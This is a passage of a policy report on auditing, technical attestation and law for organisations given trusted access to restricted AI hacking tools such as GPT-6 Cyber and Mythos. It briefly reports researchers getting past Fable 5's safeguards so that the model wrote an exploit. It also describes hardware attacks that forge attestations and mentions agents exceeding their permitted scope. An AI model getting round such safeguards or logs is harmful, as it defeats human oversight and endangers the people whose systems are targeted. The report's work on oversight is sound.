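A firm that does well under these standards should have fewer forgotten accounts and better protection for its findings. But none of the standards requires an auditor to check that a hacking session had the target owner's permission, or to compare the firm's log with an AI developer's.

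Two publications from 2026 come closer to the subject, but neither is an audit standard for organisations with trusted access. The RUSI paper is about outside evaluators of AI models, and the ten voluntary practices from CISA, NIST and the NSA are about responding to rogue agents. The developers' announcements discussed earlier don't refer customers to an audit standard.

The quickest solution may be to extend SOC 2 audits. A company describes its own controls for these audits, so a developer could require customers to include a few specific ones, such as a client's letter for every session and a monthly comparison of logs. The accounting firm would then test them along with the company's other controls.

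### Who pays the auditor?

Under CMMC, contractors choose and pay their own assessors, so an assessor who fails too many customers may lose business to a more lenient competitor. As partial safeguards, the Cyber AB authorises the assessment companies and enforces a code of conduct, government staff check the companies' own security, and assessors upload their results to a government system. The 63% first-time pass rate suggests that assessors don't simply approve whoever pays them, though it doesn't show whether any passes were too generous.

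The developer could instead choose the auditor and charge the customer a fixed fee. The customer could then no longer shop around, but the developer earns money from the customer and might not want to hear that it should suspend a large account. It would be better for several developers to fund a common pool of auditors and assign them at random. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks take part in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, so one audit could serve both developers.

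Internal audit, which SWIFT accepts, is cheaper than external audit and keeps secrets inside the organisation. It works only if the auditors don't report to the manager whose team uses the tool, and a firm with 40 analysts may not have anyone independent enough.

Clients can also demand audits. In a survey by Redspin during the CMMC pause, only 23.3% of prime contractors (those that contract directly with the government) were relaxing their certification demands on subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells assessments, so its survey may exaggerate the demand. If testing firms that passed an audit could show clients a certificate, a ferry company could similarly refuse to hire a firm without one.

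### Who may read the findings?

An auditor with copies of a firm's records would know which unpatched flaws each client had. An auditor of 50 firms would be an attractive target for thieves and an insider at all 50 under CISA's broad definition.

Most of the audit doesn't require access to the firm's findings, exploits or client records. The auditor can check user lists, departure dates and session counts without opening a finding. To inspect storage, the auditor needs to see who can open an exploit, but not what it does. For the sampled sessions, the auditor does need to see the client's letter and the addresses the tool contacted, but can read these under supervision on the firm's own computers and leave without copies.

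The results can go to different readers in different detail:

- The firm gets the full list of failures, so that it can correct them.
- The developer gets the result of each step and the number of failures, without the clients' names.
- The public gets a certificate with its date and scope.

OpenAI, as the developer, would still need a way to learn about serious misuse. The audit contract could require the auditor to report any attack on an unauthorised target directly to OpenAI, because otherwise the firm could delay the report while it decided whether to make one.

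### What can small defenders afford?

Experience with CMMC suggests that cost could cause a similar programme for trusted access to fail. The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that assessments would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. But at the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, to prepare for Level 2, pay the assessor and fix any problems. Holland & Knight report that the US Small Business Administration has cited compliance costs approaching $600,000 for some companies.

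Only part of this money goes to assessors. The Cyber AB lists an outside IT provider, special software licences and extensive documentation among its own main burdens. Contractors already had to meet the 110 requirements before CMMC, so some of what they call the cost of certification is the cost of doing late what they had already promised to do. The Cyber AB points out that about 80% of the assessment companies are themselves small businesses and must meet the same requirements. This shows that small companies can meet them, although a company that sells security assessments has more expertise than, for example, a valve manufacturer.

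The audit described above could be much narrower. Suppose auditing the firm with 40 analysts takes 150 hours for session checks and 50 hours for everything else. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the firm would pay $40,000. For a water company with two users and 100 sessions a year, the auditor could check every session, rather than a sample, in 50 hours. Another ten hours for everything else would bring the company's bill to $12,000. That is still a lot for a small utility, but OpenAI could cover it through the $1 billion programme that already subsidises access for such organisations.

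The developer could also give defenders access to the tool immediately and require the first audit within six months. It could compare session counts automatically from the first day.

The checks can also be stricter for more capable tools, just as CMMC's checks get stricter across its three levels. For Daybreak Blue, a director's signed statement and the automatic comparison might be enough. Red customers could have an annual independent audit of users, sessions and leavers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI could add misuse drills and an inspection of stored findings. Software could repeat the simple comparisons daily, which would partly answer Davies's criticism of assessments at a single point in time.

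Whether there would be enough auditors depends on how many organisations fall into the upper levels. If 200 organisations needed an outside audit, and the pool of auditors were the size of CMMC's 92 assessment companies, each company would have about two customers. If 100,000 needed one, the developers would face the same shortage of assessors as the Pentagon. Lyndon Lattie, the head of the five-person company, told Congress the answer was to "aim the bar at the information that matters", so that fewer companies need the expensive assessment.

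Trusted access audits should prioritise organisations by what their tool can do and whose security flaws they store. A six-person testing firm with GPT-6 Cyber and exploits that work against a dozen clients' systems should be audited before a large bank that uses Blue to review its own code. When open-weight models catch up with an older restricted model, the developer could move that model's customers to lighter oversight and send the auditors to the users of its replacement.

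## What could technical attestation prove?

With technical attestation, computers could do some of the auditor's checks every time someone uses the tool. It relies on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and the public key lets anyone check that the signed data hasn't changed. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the data is true.

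It helps to decide in advance what would count as proof. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. The claim "All our sessions are authorised" specifies none of these. Who writes the records mattered in the ferry engagement, where the firm's own log left out three sessions.

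### A hardware key that signs its own model

The physical security key that OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak users holds two kinds of private key. The manufacturer installs the first kind, which signs statements about the device's model. Manufacturers usually put the same private key in a large batch of devices so that it identifies the model and not the owner. The device creates the second kind itself when the user registers the device with a website.

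At registration, the device sends OpenAI its new public key and a signed statement identifying its model. Without this statement, OpenAI couldn't distinguish the device from a laptop program imitating one. At each later login, OpenAI sends a random number, which the device signs after the user touches a button. OpenAI accepts only devices whose private keys can't be copied, synced or backed up, so a valid signature shows that the registered device took part in the login.

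Criminals often get into accounts by persuading a help desk to reset them, but OpenAI's support staff can't reset these logins. A user who has lost every registered device needs a recovery key saved earlier, and then has to wait 48 hours.

A hardware key can't show who is using it or why. In the ferry engagement, a freelancer used a sick colleague's login. A hardware key would have stopped him if all he had was her password, but she could have lent him the key. Malicious software on her laptop could also use her session once she had logged in. The analyst who attacked his landlord's server would have logged in with his own key and passed every check.

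### How a computer proves which software it runs

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area within a computer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data there before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the core of the operating system can't read that memory, and debugging features are off.

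The environment can also prove to an outsider which software it contains. This is remote attestation, and it depends on hashes, the fixed-length fingerprints that Anthropic also uses in its ledger of findings. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The proof has four steps:

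1. *Measurement.* The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. *Signature.* The outsider sends a random number. The chip signs the measurement together with this number, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. *Comparison.* The outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with the value the approved software should have.
4. *Key release.* If the two match, the outsider sends the environment a secret key that it needs for its work. Altered software has a different measurement and gets no key.

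Anthropic describes a design of this kind for its own servers, in which attestation determines which software may use the keys to customers' encrypted data.

The comparison is only as reliable as the expected value. If the software's source code is public, outsiders can inspect it, compile it and, if the build is repeatable, compute the value themselves. Otherwise they have to trust someone else's account of what the value represents. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for running language models in sealed environments, criticises Google's closed Private AI Compute as difficult to verify. Approved software can also contain bugs. Every legitimate update changes the measurement, so whoever approves the new expected values has considerable power and needs supervision too.

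AI companies have so far used attestation mainly to reassure their users. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple processes some iPhone requests in attested environments and that Meta does the same for WhatsApp. On November 25, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, the stricter privacy design mentioned earlier, with a small group of business customers. It is still acquiring the hardware for a wider release, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details or named the customers, according to the Chinese news report *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* from IT之家.

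In all these systems, the user checks the provider's computer, but to control insiders, the developer would have to check the customer's. Suppose the hypothetical testing firm sends every request through a gateway, a server that logs the request and passes it on. The developer could encrypt the firm's API key so that only the approved gateway software, running in an attested environment, can decrypt it, and the analysts would never see it. The analyst in the ferry engagement then couldn't have run three sessions from a rented server, because that server would have had no key to send.

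This works only if the gateway is the sole route to the model. The firm would have to switch off sign-in through ChatGPT and Codex for the restricted tool, or put that sign-in behind a similar check. Attestation of the gateway also does not cover the analyst's laptop. Someone who obtains a working exploit through the gateway, in a session that looks legitimate, can still run it by hand from another machine.

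### What sealed processing costs

Published figures for the slowdown from confidential mode vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text per second in confidential mode, with a smaller loss for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured how long users waited, and found that waits rose by about 21% for one model and 27–30% for a larger one.

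In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss on the newer B200 chips of 1–3% with careful configuration, but 30–40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the low figure, though they published the high one too.

The alternatives are far slower. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so nobody needs to trust a sealed environment. *OpenPcc* cites one such system that produced about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes.

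These figures are for running a whole language model. The firm's gateway only has to check, log and forward requests, which takes much less computing, so overhead is unlikely to be the main objection to it.

### When the customer owns the machine

A more serious objection is that the hardware can be defeated. In autumn 2025, several academic teams defeated trusted execution environments on Intel and AMD processors by fitting a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. A hobbyist could afford the equipment. These processors encrypted the same data at the same address identically every time, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secrets, including, in some attacks, the key that signs attestations. Someone with that key can sign a statement that the approved software is running when it isn't.

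Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked cages protect the hardware and the customer mainly wants protection from other software. It is much less reassuring if the testing firm keeps the gateway in its own office, because the developer then wants protection from the machine's owner. A penetration-testing firm is also unusually likely to employ someone who could build the circuit board.

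A lone analyst would probably find an easier way to cheat than opening up the firm's server. The physical attacks matter more if the person in charge of the servers is dishonest, or if the whole firm wants to mislead the developer. Hosting the gateway with a cloud company would remove most of this risk, since neither the analysts nor the director could touch the hardware. The firm would then have to trust the cloud company's staff, who would have physical access to the hardware.

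### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is tamper-evident if anyone who changes an old entry leaves a trace. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many records into a single hash called the root. The firm hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until only the root remains.

In a log of four records, A, B, C and D, the tree has a hash for the pair AB, another for CD, and the root above them. To prove that C is in the log, the firm gives an auditor C, the hash of D and the hash of AB. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get the hash of CD, and combines that with the hash of AB. The result should match the root. The proof needs two hashes because four records make two levels of pairs.

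A tree of 1,048,576 (2^20) records has 20 levels, so the proof needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, whereas a list of every record's hash would take up about 34 megabytes. Doubling the number of records adds only 32 bytes to the proof. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such trees for billions of certificates. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes applying the same idea to AI agents, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

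The tree is useful only if someone outside the firm keeps a copy of the root. Suppose the firm sends the developer a new root every hour. If a manager later edits a session record from March, every hash above that record changes, including the root, which no longer matches the developer's copy. If the firm held the only copy, the manager could rebuild the tree. The manager could still edit a record before the firm sends the next root, so shorter intervals are safer. They also need little storage, since hourly roots add up to about 280 kilobytes a year.

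This would fill a gap where customers store their own records. OpenAI requires Private Safety Processing for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention, and the customer controls the storage. OpenAI could use the roots to confirm that a transcript the customer gave investigators was the original, without having kept the text itself. If the customer had deleted the record, the investigators would at least know that something was missing.

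### The session nobody logged

A Merkle tree can't reveal a session that never entered it. In the ferry engagement, the firm could build a valid tree from its 61 logged sessions, and every proof would succeed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, guarantees that nobody can secretly change, delete or reorder recorded events. But it lists completeness as a non-goal, because some events may never reach the recorder.

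An event can also go missing from the log by accident, for instance when a server crashes after an agent acts but before the record reaches the disk. The gateway should therefore save each record before it lets the action proceed. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) builds and measures a recorder like this for single policy decisions.

To show that a log is complete, an auditor needs a second record written by someone other than the log's keeper. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent contacts should provide this record. The service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner then doesn't have to trust the agent or the company that runs it.

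Receipts from the systems an agent deals with could work well when the agent books flights or moves money between banks. They cover only part of the problem for hacking tools, because a server under attack is very unlikely to issue a receipt. But the developer receives every request to the model and could sign a receipt for each one. If the firm had only 61 records to match 64 receipts, it would need to explain the other three.

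A firm that trusts the developer's own session count may not need signed receipts. They become useful in a dispute, because they prevent either side from later changing its account of what the other sent.

### A scope that the target's owner signs

A client of the testing firm signs a contract listing its addresses, and someone at the firm then types the addresses into the tool. Nothing checks that the typed list matches the signed one, which is how the landlord's server was included in the ferry job.

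A signed authorisation would close this gap by putting the client's permission in a file that the tool can read. The ferry company would list the addresses, the permitted actions, the name of the testing firm and an expiry date, and sign the file with its private key. A second person at the firm, who doesn't work on the job, would add the analysts' names and sign as well. Before every action, the gateway would check both signatures, the date and the address. If the analyst added his landlord's server to the list, the file would no longer match the ferry company's signature, and the gateway would block the attack.

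*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents in general. It is modelled on the mandate in civil law, by which one person authorises another to act for them. Each permission in the file names a tool, limits what the agent may ask of it, and states whether the agent may go ahead, must wait for a person to confirm, or may not act. A permission can also include a quota. In the earlier clinic example, a quota of ten patient records would have expressed what the client allowed, provided the gateway could count the records. The proxy, Racioppi's equivalent of the gateway, refuses anything that no permission covers.

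The proxy decides without using a language model, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't make it grant an exception. An agent may pass some of its authority to another agent, but never more than it has. The client can withdraw permission at any time, and the proxy stops everything if its list of withdrawals is out of date.

The system is still being built, and Racioppi gives targets rather than results. One target is for checking to add no more than 5% to a tool's typical running time in 95% of automatic calls. Penetration testing could also be a hard case for this design. A permission can easily limit a payment tool to $500, but a hacking agent mostly writes its own commands, and it is hard to predict which addresses a script will contact by reading it. The firm would need to enforce the address list on the network, where the gateway can detect the actual connections.

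A signature also doesn't show when someone made it, because signers can set their own clocks. A client might sign a permission the day after a session to help the firm out of trouble. *NovaFabric* (2026), another design for recording agent sessions, adds a timestamp from a trusted outside service. The same kind of timestamp on the ferry company's file would expose a late signature.

### What a second person's approval is worth

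The second signature is meant to stop a lone insider. At Trenchant, Peter Williams copied exploits without anyone else's approval. Under a two-person rule, the system would have released the files only after a second person signed, so he would have had to recruit or deceive a colleague.

It matters what the second person signs. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. An AI agent sends such an email to a press address. The agent's log shows that an employee clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for that recipient and file. If the server's log is complete, Zhao counts the email as a violation, and one violation is enough to disprove the claim that every such email was approved. Zhao also quotes a draft internet standard, under which such confirmations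 "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

The testing firm's approver should therefore sign the exact addresses, actions and dates, because a general "OK" for the ferry job could be read as covering the landlord's server.

Zhao accepts that technical attestation cannot show what the approver understood. The manager who marked 61 sessions as reviewed in ten minutes might sign authorisation files just as quickly, but each signature would record her name and the time for an auditor to check.

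### Comparing two private lists

So far, to check sessions against clients' letters, either the firm has had to reveal its clients or the developer has had to trust the firm's answer. The two could instead run the check in a sealed environment. The firm loads its signed authorisations, the developer loads its list of sessions, and both confirm through attestation that the environment is running the comparison program they agreed on. The environment outputs only the number of sessions without a matching authorisation.

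*Attestable Audits* (2025) tried something similar for AI evaluation, running safety benchmarks on a small language model inside sealed environments in Amazon's cloud so that others could verify the results. The work was about 100 times slower and 21.7 times as expensive as on ordinary AI hardware, mainly because the environments had no graphics chips. The sealing itself accounted for a factor of about two.

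The firm's comparison would match dates, accounts and addresses for 18,432 sessions a year, so it wouldn't need a language model. An ordinary processor could do it in seconds, even at half speed. The addresses would be harder to obtain, because the developer doesn't always see which systems a tool contacts. The gateway would have to supply them, and its log would need the protections described above.

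### One design for the testing firm

If the ferry engagement used these mechanisms together, the ferry company would sign its list of addresses, and a manager who isn't on the job would approve the list and the two analysts. Each analyst would log in with a hardware key and send requests through an attested gateway in a cloud data centre. Only the gateway could use the firm's API key, and it would block connections to unlisted addresses. It would also log every session and send a root to the developer each hour. Once a month, the sealed program would compare the developer's sessions with the firm's authorisations.

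Technical attestation would have stopped the attack on the landlord's server, because the ferry company never signed for that address. It would also have stopped the three unlogged sessions, because the rented server couldn't have used the API key. The freelancer would have had a harder time, because he or she would have needed the sick analyst's device. Attestation would have done nothing about the complaint that the firm dismissed. The exploit would also still be in the backup, because a signed deletion certificate is as easy to get wrong as an unsigned one.

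Most of the design doesn't exist yet in trusted access programmes:

| Part | What it would prove | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key with a signed model statement | The registered device took part in the login | In use for individual Daybreak accounts |
| Attested environment on the provider's servers | Which software processes the user's data | OpenAI is testing it with a few customers; Apple and Meta use it in consumer products |
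| Attested gateway for the customer's requests | The approved logging software handled the requests | The technology exists in cloud services; OpenAI and Anthropic have announced no such requirement |
| Merkle tree with roots held outside the firm | Nobody has changed the recorded sessions | In use for website certificates; a proposal for AI agents |
| Receipts signed by the receiving service | How many requests arrived | A proposal, from Figuera |
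| Scope signed by the target's owner and checked before each action | The owner's key approved this address until this date | A proposal; Racioppi's system is under construction |
| Second person's signature | Two people's keys approved the job | Common for large bank payments; OpenAI and Anthropic have announced no such requirement |
| Sealed comparison of sessions and authorisations | How many sessions lack an authorisation | An untested idea; researchers have run AI benchmarks in sealed environments |

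A small firm could adopt some of these measures now. Hardware keys are on sale, and a gateway that blocks unlisted addresses is ordinary network equipment. Of the newer measures, the signed scope probably offers the most benefit for the least effort, since clients already sign something for each job. The attested gateway is most useful for a large firm whose reports the developer has reason to doubt, and is harder to justify for an honest firm with two users.

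### Valid signatures on a false list

Technical attestation would not have protected the dental practice. The ferry company's IT manager would still have signed a two-year-old list that included the practice's addresses. His signature and the date would have been valid, and the second approver would have had no reason to object. The gateway would have let the agent scan a business that had never agreed to it, though the unalterable record of the scan would help to show afterwards who had made the mistake.

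The tool can test some statements about a target. Organisations that certify websites commonly ask applicants to show that they control a site by placing a code on it. The testing firm could ask for the same on every machine in the scope. The IT manager couldn't have placed a code on the dental practice's server, so this check would have revealed the mistake before the test.

But control isn't the same as permission. A criminal who has broken into a server can also place a code on it. A hosting company controls the machine that stores a clinic's patient records, but it isn't entitled to let strangers read them. A client may also own a system and lie about its purpose, for example by presenting a former partner's phone as a company device. To detect such a lie, someone at the firm has to ask who else uses the system and speak to them.

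## Which laws reach the organisations that hold access?

The new laws on advanced AI mostly bind the companies that develop it. Approved organisations come under older laws on cybersecurity, classified information and computer crime, few of which cover what their staff do to other people's systems. The closest match is an EU rule on security tests at banks.

### Laws for AI developers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The risks include those from the models' use, so a provider would probably have to consider misuse by approved customers. A voluntary code of practice for these duties lists restricting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, but the provider does the vetting.

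The AI Act also requires organisations that use a "high-risk" AI system to assign competent people to oversee it and to keep its logs for at least six months. These duties would be a good start for trusted access, but the high-risk list covers areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and doesn't include security testing. The nearest category, safety components of critical infrastructure, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, according to the Act's recitals. A company that sorts job applications with AI would therefore have a firmer duty to supervise it than one that uses GPT-6 Cyber for penetration testing.

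Illinois has the strongest outside check. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the audit's result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The governor signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

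The auditor examines whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and the act's other transparency rules. The audit report must also cover the developer's internal controls, and here the act mentions the developer's employees and contractors but not its customers. An auditor might therefore investigate a case like that of the contractor's employee who used Mythos Preview without permission, but would have no reason to visit a testing firm.

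Most insider misuse would also be too small for the Illinois act, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Even at that scale, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that large on a hospital network would count if an unsupervised agent carried it out, but if an analyst personally directed it, the developer could argue that it fell outside the definition.

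The act could still reach customers indirectly, because a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require OpenAI to commit in its framework to inspecting every Red customer once a year, but if OpenAI did, the auditor would check whether it carried out the inspections.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar definitions and penalties. It doesn't require an audit, but it lets the state's regulator make further rules. Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The term usually covers death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the intrusions during the Irregular tests would probably not have qualified. The New York act also lets developers argue that someone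 else was responsible for the harm. OpenAI could therefore blame a customer that failed to supervise its analyst, even though the act doesn't require the customer to do so.

California's governor approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). It creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety risks of AI systems. A State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version defines the audits as examinations of an AI system or model, so they wouldn't cover how a customer's analysts use it. The 2025 text of a separate bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report misconduct by them.

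OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is about the signatories' own conduct, and customers such as hospitals and testing firms haven't signed it.

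### Laws for approved organisations

US contractors with access to classified information must run an insider threat programme under a federal rule called the NISPOM. They must appoint a senior official, train their staff, monitor activity on classified networks and inspect themselves every year. Government officials also review the contractors as an outside check.

However, the rule defines an insider threat as potential harm to US national security and mainly protects classified information. A contractor would normally use a hosted model such as GPT-6 Cyber over an unclassified network, where the monitoring duty doesn't apply. The rule does require contractors to report adverse information about employees with security clearances. An employer would probably have to tell the government if it found out that a cleared analyst had attacked his landlord's server. This duty comes from the analyst's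 clearance, so it doesn't cover a colleague who uses the same tool without a clearance.

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, health and managed security services, which include penetration testing according to its recitals. These organisations must control access, manage risks from their staff and protect the systems they use for their work. More detailed EU rules also require security providers to keep logs and remove access when people leave or change jobs. These rules are useful against the theft of findings because the firm's bug tracker is one of its own systems, unlike the landlord's server.

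NIS2 also requires the organisations it covers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Damage to outsiders can make an incident significant, but the duty covers only incidents that affect the organisation's services. A testing firm could argue that it need not report its analyst's private attack on a stranger because the attack did not affect the firm's services.

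Under NIS2, authorities can inspect the largest organisations at any time, but normally inspect a medium-sized testing firm only after receiving evidence of a breach. The directive usually exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and turnover of up to €10 million, so the hypothetical firm with 40 analysts could be exempt if it has few other employees.

The EU's DORA regulation goes furthest, but only for the financial sector. Financial authorities select important banks and other institutions, which must test their live systems with a realistic attack, usually every three years. The authorities validate the scope of the test. Outside testers must be reputable, carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the test's risks, including how they protect the institution's confidential information.

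If the hypothetical firm used GPT-6 Cyber for such a test, outsiders would have examined its planned targets and its handling of risk. This comes close to verified oversight, even though legislators wrote the rule without trusted access in mind. But the rule covers only one kind of test, and the same analysts could use the same tool for a ferry company the next day without any of these checks. DORA requires access limits and internal audits for a bank's everyday use of the tool, but these mainly protect the bank.

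Singapore has licensed penetration-testing firms since 2022. For each job, they must record the client, the date, the type of service and the person who did the work, and keep the record for at least three years. In the ferry engagement, the firm would have broken this rule by naming the sick analyst instead of the freelancer. The landlord's server wouldn't have appeared in the record, because the law doesn't require a list of targets. A bank that tests its own systems doesn't need a licence.

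### Criminal law

Computer-misuse laws apply to the analyst personally, whatever tool the analyst uses. Breaking into the landlord's server would be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

The US act is less useful when an insider misuses legitimate access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he didn't "exceed authorized access", because that requires obtaining information that is off limits to the user, and his reason for looking didn't matter. An analyst who opens an exploit in order to sell it might therefore not violate the act by opening it, if he was allowed to do so. Prosecutors could still charge him with theft of trade secrets, as they did Peter Williams.

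Criminal law also deals poorly with accidents. Under the British act, the accused must know that the access is unauthorised, so the analysts who scanned the dental practice by mistake would probably not be guilty. If an AI agent went outside its permitted scope overnight, perhaps nobody would have the necessary intent.

An EU directive from 2013 gives employers a reason to supervise their staff. Member states must be able to hold a company liable if poor supervision allowed an employee to commit a computer crime for the company's benefit. This would cover an analyst who stole a competitor's secrets for the firm, but not the attack on the landlord, because the firm gained nothing from it. The police usually become involved only after someone has discovered an attack.

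### The export directive of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which were three days old. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

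Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The directive came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote a demonstration exploit for one.

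Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later reported that all eight other models it had tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This is Anthropic's own evidence, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

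Some Glasswing partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* quotes a Bloomberg report that banks and technology firms were still using it. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed they had access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join but then told it would not get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep the preview.

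On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and quick notice of significant misuse.

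The directive showed that the government could cut off access within hours, but it gave officials no information about how anyone was using the models. To find foreign intelligence users, officials would have needed to know who was behind each account, and Anthropic couldn't even tell them the users' nationalities. Published descriptions of the June 26 letter don't mention any check on how the listed organisations supervised their staff, and a malicious analyst at one of them would have regained access along with everyone else.

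The order also gave customers a legal reason to control which of their people could use a restricted model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees or contractors might reach such a model through internal tools and agents. But nationality is a poor guide to insider risk. The two security professionals who attacked companies with BlackCat ransomware were Americans.

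The government's legal authority is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software isn't an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and didn't need to.

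| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Does it cover attacks on outsiders? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Indirectly, as a risk the developer assesses | AI Office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Follow a published safety framework | Only catastrophic ones with no meaningful human oversight | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
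| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Follow a published safety framework | As in Illinois | Reports to a state regulator, but no required audit |
| California SB 813 | Framework for independent assessors | Assessment of AI systems' safety risks | No clear link to customers' staff | The assessors |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and a board committee | No reported rule for customers | External auditor, without legal force |
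| June 2026 directive, now lifted | Anthropic | A licence for foreign nationals' access | No, it controlled who had access | Commerce Department approval |
| NISPOM | US contractors with classified access | An insider threat programme | Rarely | Government reviews |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Protect their systems and report significant incidents | Unclear | Inspections, often only after evidence of a breach |
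| DORA's tests | Selected financial institutions and their testers | A realistic attack by suitable testers | Only in the required test | Validated scope and an independent report on the tester |
| Singapore's licensing law | Firms that sell penetration tests | A licence and a record of each job | Partly, but without a list of targets | Regulator |
| Computer-misuse laws | Individuals, and sometimes employers | No unauthorised access | Yes, if intentional | Police and courts, after the event |

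### Licences, registers and mandatory reports

A government could extend Singapore's approach by licensing every organisation that uses a restricted AI security tool, including those that test only their own systems. To keep the licence, the organisation would have to record the permission for each target and pass an audit.

The main objection to licensing is delay, because a regulator with hundreds of thousands of potential users to license would face the same shortage of assessors as CMMC. Attackers with open-weight models also wouldn't apply for a licence. It would therefore make sense to license only users of the most permissive tools, such as GPT-6 Cyber, and exempt a water company that scans its own code with a weaker model.

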